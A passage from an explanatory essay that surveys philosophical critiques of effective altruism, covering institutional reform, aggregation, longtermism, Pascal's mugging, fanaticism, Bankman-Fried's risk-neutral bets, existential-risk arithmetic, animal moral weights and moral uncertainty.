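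Reviewers disagree about how much the activists' accounts prove. Dan Boscov-Ellen, in Oxford Public Philosophy's *The Poverty of Effective Altruism*, finds the value of their work "immediately obvious to the reader". But the groups that won the grants may also do obviously valuable work. Daniel Weltman, in *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, a review named after the book, often can't tell whether the contributors think effective altruists are wrong about what works or wrong to prefer it. Sanders, for example, doesn't make clear how effective she thinks her own work is. Weltman considers many of the objections important but finds that the contributors engage little with what effective altruists have written. He also notes that the book does not discuss effective altruists' aid to people alive today, so it gives a donor no direct reason to stop buying bed nets.

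### The institutional critique

Srinivasan and Crary both contribute to what philosophers call the institutional critique, the objection that effective altruism favours measurable charity over changing the institutions that cause poverty and suffering. As an argument it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Unjust institutions cause much of the world's poverty and suffering.
2. Trying to change them would do more good than relieving their effects.
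3. Effective altruists' methods undervalue such attempts.
4. Effective altruists therefore spend too little on changing institutions.

Whether the second premise is true depends on the odds of success. At $4,000 a life, $4 million spent on nets saves about 1,000 people. A $4 million campaign that would save 200,000 people if it succeeded has an expected value of 2,000 lives if its chance of success is 1%, which is more than the nets save, but only 200 lives if the chance is 0.1%. Nobody can tell in advance which of those two probabilities is right.

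The third premise could describe a bias in practice, which better estimates would reduce. MacAskill has admitted to this kind of worry, citing the activist Henry Spira's campaign against experiments on cats at a New York museum. The campaign spared only about a dozen animals, so a narrow calculation would have counted against it, but it was the animal movement's first real victory and helped the movement win others.

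Crary believes the flaw is one of principle. She doubts that anyone should judge attempts to change a society's norms by their causal effects at all. Her view has some merit, since the campaign for women's votes was just even when it was unlikely to succeed. But campaigners also have to choose between tactics, and they can hardly do so without asking which are likely to work.

In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, Berkey (2017) argues that no version of the critique is both plausible and at odds with effective altruism. He takes the movement's core claims to be that well-off people have strong reasons to give, that improving welfare is one important aim among possible others, that efficient efforts deserve preference, and that people should use the best available evidence to identify them. A critic who thinks political reform would do more good can accept all of this. To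 disagree with effective altruism, the critic would have to hold that donors should fund reform even when it will probably fail and the same money would almost certainly save lives. Berkey finds that view unacceptable. He told Knowledge at Wharton that political work and giving may both be morally required, and he was puzzled by people who would vote for a large tax increase to help the poor but won't give the same money voluntarily.

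Jeff McMahan, an Oxford philosopher, defends effective altruism's focus on individual action in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016). He writes that he is "neither a community nor a state" and can decide only what he himself will do. He argues that some people should work on institutions while others help the poor directly, and that nobody blames a doctor who treats the victims of a war for failing to end war. But he takes seriously economists' evidence that aid can prop up bad governments.

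His reply suits small donors better than large funders. Suppose that 1,000 donors have $4,000 each, and that a campaign would save 5,000 lives if they all paid for it and none otherwise. A donor who expects the others to buy nets should buy nets too. Each then saves one life, and together they save 4,000 fewer people than the campaign would have. A foundation with $4 million could pay for the campaign by itself. Broi (2019), in *Effective altruism and systemic change*, advises critics to question working assumptions such as diminishing returns, the idea that each extra dollar does less good than the one before. This campaign does not fit that assumption, because it saves no one until the last $4,000 is given.

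The blogger Scott Alexander worries that effective altruists would do politics badly. In *Beware Systemic Change* (2015), he observes that almost nobody opposes curing the sick, but political campaigns have opponents. If some altruists give $10 million to the Democrats and others give $10 million to the Republicans, neither party gains an advantage, and the sick and hungry miss out on $20 million. Well-educated people have made terrible political mistakes, including support for Stalin and eugenics. Alexander uses Engels as a warning, because the revolutions that Marx inspired led to mass murder. He also fears that political quarrels would split the movement and discourage people from joining.

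Alexander later added a note that he was no longer sure about the first part of his argument, and that other benefits might outweigh the damage to the movement. His point about donations cancelling each other out applies only where the two sides are well matched. He cites corporate subsidies as something that people across the political spectrum oppose, so a campaign against them could succeed without starting a bidding war.

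### Where the money goes

Effective altruist funders have always funded some work besides bed nets, including attempts to change institutions. Berkey notes that Open Philanthropy worked on several areas of US policy and GiveWell on criminal justice reform. Founders Pledge backed a lobbying group on climate change, and campaigns to make companies treat animals better also aim to change institutions, though not in the way Crary wants.

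Jacob Davis reports in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that of the roughly $840 million Coefficient Giving granted in 2025, nearly $490 million (58%) went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million (18%) went to global health and development. These totals group grants by cause, so they don't separate policy and advocacy from research or services. But they count against the simplest form of the charge that effective altruism favors what is easy to measure, since the largest share went to work whose results are much harder to measure than those of bed nets.

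Davis largely accepts the movement's founding principles, but thinks they now matter less than supporting a privileged subculture around the technology industry, with its own conferences, think tanks and fellowships. He also argues that AI safety isn't neglected, because the AI company Anthropic went public at a value of around $1.5 trillion. But that valuation reflects what investors expect to earn, and is little evidence of how much anyone spends on safety. Global health also still receives funding. Coefficient Giving's $212 million for nets in the DRC is more than its 2025 total for global health, although the nets are for a three-year period.

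Elizabeth Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, also attacks the people more than the method. Scharpf, an economist who founded a business making affordable menstrual pads in Rwanda, says development economists were measuring cost-effectiveness long before effective altruism existed. Three of them, Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, won the 2019 Nobel prize for testing anti-poverty programmes with randomised trials. She accuses Silicon Valley of taking credit for their work and using it to excuse reckless money-making. If she is right about the history, the method has more respectable origins than its critics suppose.

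Crary now directs her argument at AI companies. In an April 2026 talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) said that treating philanthropy as strategic investment lets the very rich see themselves as great altruists while the system that enriched them escapes scrutiny. She wants to keep private money out of politics, journalism and education. Davis and Scharpf could both be right even if her argument is wrong, because their complaints would lose their force if the same methods served different people.

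### The child in front of you

Temkin's 2022 book includes a thought experiment called Sudden Epiphany, in which a well-off man is about to jump into the water to save a drowning child when he realises that this would ruin his expensive watch. If he lets the child drown, he can sell the watch and donate the money to save more lives. At $3,700 per life saved, the proceeds from an $18,500 watch would save five people. Most people think he must jump in anyway. The example is awkward for effective altruists because Singer's argument starts from the conviction that a passer-by must save a child drowning in a pond, but if the man always had to do the most good, he would have to let the child die.

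Temkin concludes that there is more to being good than doing the most good. A utilitarian could answer that a habit of rescuing a drowning child immediately, without stopping to calculate, saves more lives in the long run. But this makes a bystander's duty depend on the usefulness of the habit, and most of us think the bystander owes the rescue to the child.

McMahan warns against explaining such duties by the importance of one's own life and projects. If "it's my life" excused a person from saving a stranger, it should also excuse him for killing one when he had just as much at stake. This is a good reply to critics who rely on personal projects, but it has less force against Srinivasan's example of the bereaved friend, where the reason to stay is the friend's distress.

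Such ties can be expensive. When an interviewer asked Singer in 1999 about paying for the care of his mother, who had Alzheimer's disease, he said it was probably not the best use of his money. Adams argues in the anthology that Singer was right to pay and should have said so. *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* calculates that nursing care at £800 a week costs about £200,000 over five years, enough to prevent the deaths of fifty children on effective altruists' estimates. The reviewer thinks Singer may have been entitled to spend the money, but understands why the figures made him hesitate. If rich people mostly know other rich people, looking after their own also helps to keep wealth among the rich.

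Other philosophers object to aggregation, the adding up of benefits and harms to different people. In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), John Taurek imagined having a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin, to give all six the same chance. He reasoned that nobody suffers five deaths, since each person loses only his or her own life. On this view, MacAskill would have done nothing wrong by supporting the fistula hospital, even if another charity could help more people. A drawback of the view is that Taurek would also toss a coin between saving one person and saving a million.

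T. M. Scanlon takes a less extreme position in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that people can object to a principle only on their own behalf, so small complaints don't add up to a large one. His example is a technician receiving painful electric shocks in a television station. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a football match to millions of viewers, but no viewer's loss comes close to his, so we should rescue him however many people are watching. When the claims are equally strong, Scanlon thinks we should help the greater number. He can therefore agree that a donor should choose the charity that saves more lives.

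He has more reason to object to GiveWell's common scale. Under its 2023 weights, doubling the consumption of 117 very poor people for a year counts for slightly more than preventing a young child's death. But the child has much more to lose than any one of the 117.

Donors, however, usually change people's chances rather than choose between known individuals. In Ituri, each additional child under a net has roughly a 1 in 120 chance of being saved by it. On GiveWell's scale, that chance is worth 116 ÷ 120, or 0.97 units, almost the same as doubling one person's consumption for a year. Seen this way, the trade is between two modest benefits. Philosophers disagree about whether to compare people's chances beforehand or what they end up losing, and on the second approach the objection stands.

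Effective altruists can also accept rights and duties, and use their sums only to choose among the options these leave open. Clark and Pummer, in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, follow MacAskill in describing the project as doing the most good without violating side-constraints, which are moral limits on what one may do even for a good result. Temkin, in his *2017 Lectures* at Oxford, called doing the most good one very important factor among several. To give the right answer in Sudden Epiphany, the limits must include duties to help as well as duties not to harm, because the man who keeps his watch dry fails to save the child but doesn't attack anyone. If he accepts both kinds of duty, he saves the child, looks after his mother and consoles his friend, and then uses the estimates to decide where to give.

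Srinivasan anticipated this argument and replied that a movement that asks people only to help more effectively offers no new moral insight. But the advice can still change what donors do. Many decent people give to guide dog charities, although by Berkey's figures the money for one dog would pay to cure at least 800 people of blindness in poor countries.

It is harder to say how much money donors have left over to give. Someone who owes a neighbour $100 can't settle the debt by giving the money to a needier stranger. If part of the wealth of rich countries comes from exploiting poor ones, as Crary believes, part of what donors regard as their own to give already belongs to someone else. Donors can't work out how much they owe, or to whom, from an estimate of the cost per life saved.

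## Should huge numbers and small probabilities decide where money goes?

GiveWell's estimate for bed nets multiplies quantities that researchers can at least try to measure. Other effective altruist calculations multiply a small, guessed number by a vast one, and the resulting benefit is larger than anything a malaria charity can offer. Most of these calculations support longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. Longtermists give special weight to existential risks, the risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

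The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known calculation in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). He estimated that a civilisation that spread through space and ran minds on computers could support at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Suppose that this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, and that someone can reduce existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is

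10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom described the gain as worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". That is 10²⁰ lives, ten billion times fewer than his own calculation gives. The slip doesn't affect his conclusion, because either number is far larger than the eight billion or so people a present-day charity could save at most. Donors have little reason to check the inputs to a calculation when even an error that large doesn't change the conclusion.

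### The mugger and the devil

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) had himself shown where such reasoning can lead. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is therefore 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

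Earlier in the conversation, when the mugger offered to repay him 2,000 times over, Pascal sensibly replied that he trusted a large promise less than a small one. If his trust always fell as fast as the promises grew, larger promises would gain the mugger nothing. But Pascal then named a single probability for any promise, however generous, so the mugger only had to pick a big enough number. Karnofsky's adjustment for weak evidence also helps, though how much depends on the prior. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future. In it, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, arguing that everyday actions have a tiny chance of affecting what happens to humanity.

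Ignoring such offers is harder than it looks, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by 0.1%. Each swap looks like an improvement. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

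There are three ways to respond. The first is to accept that the final ticket is better than the first. This is fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any certain modest good (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). The second is to refuse one of the swaps, passing up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. The third is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who does that may prefer each ticket to the one before and also prefer the first to the last, so the devil could charge them a small fee for every swap and bring them back to the ticket they started with.

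Timidity is the most natural choice, but it has odd results. One way to be timid is to cap how much value the world can contain. How much good you can do then depends on how close the world already is to the cap. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty might count for almost nothing if enough wonderful things had happened in distant galaxies long ago. Another way is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. But ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable, so this rule would ignore all of them.

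Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, concludes that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be better than a certain but modest one. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on saving one person from malaria for certain or on research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. He thinks the research is the better option, however small the chance. He admits that this feels wrong but distrusts the feeling, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than a safe one.

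Wilkinson's most original argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose you think a safe option is at least as good as a risky one, but you don't know how much value there was in that civilisation. For some kinds of uncertainty about the past, the risky option gives a better chance of reaching any given level of total value, past and future combined, so you should prefer it. But you also know that if you studied the Indus Valley until you had no uncertainty left, you would return to your original view, whatever you had found. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

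The argument assumes that a donor should judge an option by the total value of the whole universe. A donor who considers only the difference her gift makes can ignore the Indus Valley, but she may then choose an option that gives a worse chance of every good total. Fanaticism also gets stranger when infinite goods are possible. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but spend nearly everything on research into infinite value, because they can never be certain that it is impossible. All three ways out are uncomfortable, so the absurdity of paying the mugger is not enough to refute the reasoning behind it, though it is a good reason not to base a budget on that reasoning alone.

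### Bankman-Fried's bet

Sam Bankman-Fried accepted a similar conclusion in public, a few months before FTX collapsed. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of making it disappear. Bankman-Fried was willing to play on the assumption that the two Earths could not interact, since people might otherwise have colonised the second one anyway. When Cowen asked about playing repeatedly, Bankman-Fried answered that this might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

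Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds:

expected value = 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22 Earths

chance that anything is left = 0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.12%

The expected value is up 22%, but all of it comes from a roughly 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths. Since every further round raises the expected value, a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop. Risk neutrality makes more sense for a small donor than for someone staking everyone's lives on one bet, because if one of a thousand donors backs a promising project that fails, the other 999 projects continue and the results average out.

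FTX failed in November 2022, after billions of dollars of its customers' money had gone to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. After Kaplan described him as someone who would stake all life on earth on a coin flip, Cowen (2024) reposted his own exchange with Bankman-Fried in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. Kaplan also said the money was not Bankman-Fried's to use, which is the more important point because being neutral about risk doesn't entitle anyone to gamble with other people's savings.

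MacAskill, who had urged Bankman-Fried to earn money to give it away, wrote as FTX collapsed that effective altruists "should strongly oppose 'ends justify the means' reasoning". Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* notes that some people found this odd, since by MacAskill's own account effective altruists try to do as much good as possible. His statement was consistent with his definition of effective altruism, which rules out violating moral limits, but the definition doesn't show that ambitious followers take those limits as seriously as the goal. MacAskill later said he doubted that the fraud was a calculated bet, because it made no sense as one, and blamed it mainly on hubris.

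Not everyone in the movement agrees. In the discussion of MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX*, one commenter argued that a group made up mostly of effective altruists had committed the FTX fraud partly because of this style of reasoning. He added that effective altruists, a tiny share of the world's population, were responsible for more than 10% of the largest financial frauds ever. That percentage depends on very few cases, so it is weak evidence about the movement's ideas. A full expected-value calculation would also have included the damage to customers and to the causes that lost their funding, so the fraud doesn't refute the method. But it shows that a person can use a huge expected benefit to excuse almost anything, and that the movement's leaders failed to notice that one of their largest donors was stealing.

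### Are extra people a gain?

In his calculation, Bostrom also assumes that each additional happy person makes the world better. Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, disputes this in "The New Moral Mathematics" (2022), his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He defends the intuition of neutrality, the view that creating a person with a good life is in itself neither better nor worse than not creating one. In Jan Narveson's slogan, we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On this view, extinction would still be a catastrophe for everyone it killed, but the absence of 10⁵² future people would not be a further loss.

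MacAskill rejects neutrality with an argument that builds on the work of the philosopher John Broome. A couple can have no child, have a child now who will suffer from migraines, or wait and have a different child who won't. If adding a child makes the world neither better nor worse, having either child seems exactly as good as having none, and therefore as good as having the other. But having the child without migraines is clearly better.

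A defender of neutrality can reply that having a child and not having one aren't equally good but may be impossible to rank precisely. The same may be true of a career in music and a career in law, where a small improvement to one doesn't settle the choice. But suppose a policy creates a happy person and makes somebody else slightly worse off. If the new life can't be ranked against its absence, the policy may not be worse than doing nothing, and a real harm no longer counts against it. MacAskill is right that neutrality is hard to state consistently. But most people feel that a couple who decide against having children have deprived nobody, and that intuition is at least as strong as any premise in his argument.

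### What if the risk never goes away?

Someone who agrees with MacAskill about future people can still doubt the estimates of how many there could be. Bostrom's more cautious estimate leaves out space travel and computer minds. It assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, which comes to 10¹⁶ lives, so reducing the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 10⁸ lives. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that even estimates like this are inflated.

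One mistake is to treat a tiny reduction in cumulative risk as a modest achievement. Humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to live all those lives. For it to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving that long, the risk in every century would have to be no more than about two in a million. Reducing the total risk by 10⁻⁸ would therefore be an extraordinary achievement.

A second mistake is to ignore the risks that remain. Suppose that each century of human life has value *v* and that each century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Then

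value of the future = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If *r* is 20%, the future is worth 4*v*. Removing this century's risk entirely raises it to 5*v*. The gain is one century whatever the value of *r*, because people who survive this century face the same danger in the next. At ten billion lives a century, that is still a great deal of good, but it is far below 10⁵². Thorstad's third complaint is that such estimates assume a population near the maximum the environment can support, even though birth rates have been falling as countries get richer.

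Longtermists can answer that the present is unusually dangerous and that later centuries will be much safer. If the risk fell to 0.01% per century after this one, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 more centuries if it survived this one, and cutting today's risk by one percentage point would add about 100 centuries to its expected future. The vast totals therefore depend on a forecast that humanity will become very safe and stay that way. Thorstad thinks the evidence for that forecast is poor, and nobody has a track record of forecasting over such long periods.

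### The case that doesn't need tiny probabilities

Many people who work on AI risk say none of this applies to them, because they think the danger is large and near. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, compares mainstream longtermist projects with wearing a seatbelt, voting and building safer nuclear reactors. Most arguments for dismissing the longtermist projects would also dismiss these other activities. He calls it naive, however, to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

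This defence doesn't depend on counting future generations. At $4,000 a life, $1 billion spent on bed nets saves 250,000 people. With eight billion people alive, the same money would do as much good if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points (250,000 ÷ 8 billion). That reduction is small, but not absurdly so for a sum that could pay for a large research programme.

The survey doesn't show whether $1 billion would achieve it. Even if the chance of disaster is 5%, safety research might do nothing, or might make matters worse by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. No randomised trial can measure the effect, so the donor is still relying on a guess, though evidence about AI systems can gradually improve it.

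A single donor's $4,000 gift to that programme would still have only about a one in eight billion chance of preventing extinction. Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that longtermism can survive even if we ignore very small probabilities. One reason to agree is that donors act together, and if each of them ignored their own small chance of making a difference to a project that was likely to succeed, nobody would pay for it.

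### Who chooses the inputs?

Since so much depends on guesses, it matters who makes them. In "Democratising Risk" (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both studied existential risk, argue that the field relies on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope of transcending human biology with a utilitarian view of value and a strong form of longtermism. The usual definition of existential risk therefore includes failing to reach a technological future that many people may not want. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction separately from that ideal, and to give the public more say about which risks to take. Their criticism of the definition is strong because most of Bostrom's 10⁵² lives belong to minds running on computers. Voting is a better way to decide how much risk a society should accept than a private foundation's spreadsheet, though it can't establish how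 likely a pandemic is.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). Their acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that the hope of an AI utopia distracts from the people AI companies already exploit. This history is a reason to ask whose interests a vision of the future serves, but not to think that a particular probability is wrong. It also has little to do with donors who buy bed nets and have no interest in space colonies.

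### Chickens, shrimps and moral weights

Vast numbers also appear in calculations about animals alive today. To compare helping animals with helping people, a donor needs moral weights, which are estimates of how much a given change in one kind of being's welfare counts relative to a change in another's. The research group Rethink Priorities published the most influential set in 2023, from a project led by the philosopher Bob Fischer.

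Fischer's team assumed that welfare consists of pleasure and pain. They estimated each species' welfare range, the distance between the best and worst it can feel, as a fraction of the human range. Since nobody can measure that range directly, they looked for around 90 traits that might indicate it, such as whether an animal learns from punishment or behaves as if anxious. They combined the evidence in several models and multiplied the results by the probability that the species can feel anything.

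| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002–0.869 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0–1.149 |

The figure for chickens means that an hour of the worst pain a chicken can feel counts for about a third as much as an hour of the worst pain a person can feel, not that three chickens' lives are worth one person's. The weight for shrimps is small, but farms kill roughly 440 billion of them a year. One minute of extreme suffering for each of those shrimps would count as much as the same for 14 billion people, which is more people than are alive today.

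The main dispute is whether a list of traits can reveal how intense an animal's feelings are. A chicken that learns from punishment may feel something, but we can't infer from the learning how much it feels. Some critics would rather compare neuron counts. A chicken has about 220 million neurons and a person about 86 billion, a ratio of 0.0026, which is less than a hundredth of the median in the table. Fischer's team replies that no one has shown that more neurons make pain more intense. The ranges in the table reflect this disagreement, and the one for shrimps runs from zero to more than a human being. A charity for shrimps could therefore look far better than bed nets or worthless, depending on which part of the range is right.

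### When a donor doubts the theory itself

Several of these disputes are about values, so more data won't resolve them. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty: not knowing which moral theory is right, as distinct from not knowing the facts. One proposal, which MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord develop in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), is to treat theories much like possible outcomes. A donor gives each theory a credence *c*, the probability that it is true, and multiplies it by the value *v* that the theory assigns to an option:

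value of an option = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ

Suppose a donor is 99% sure that Setiya is right about future people and 1% sure that Bostrom is. She can save 1,000 people with nets, or fund a project that saves nobody alive but adds an expected one million future lives. The nets score 1,000 on both theories. The project scores 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, so she should fund it even though she is almost certain it does no good. If the project offered Bostrom's 10³⁰ lives, a credence of one in 10²⁷ in his view would be enough for it to match the nets.

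Beckstead and Thomas prove a more general result. If a donor handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, and never prefers an option that is worse according to all her theories, her scale of value must be a weighted sum of the theories' scales. If one of those scales has no upper limit, neither does the sum. Any credence in a fanatical theory then makes the donor fanatical, so she can't escape the mugger just by thinking fanaticism is probably false.

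The example also assumes that a life counts for the same amount on both theories, but there is no agreed way to convert one theory's units into another's. MacAskill and his co-authors suggest rescaling the theories so that none has more influence merely because it uses bigger numbers. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend a simpler rule, My Favourite Theory, under which people follow whichever theory they find most likely. This prevents extreme theories from dominating decisions, but a donor who is 51% sure that chickens feel nothing that matters would have to ignore the other 49%, even if she could help millions of them for a dollar. A funder that divides its budget among worldviews avoids both results, because a theory given a tenth of the money still gets a tenth, however many lives it implies could be saved.
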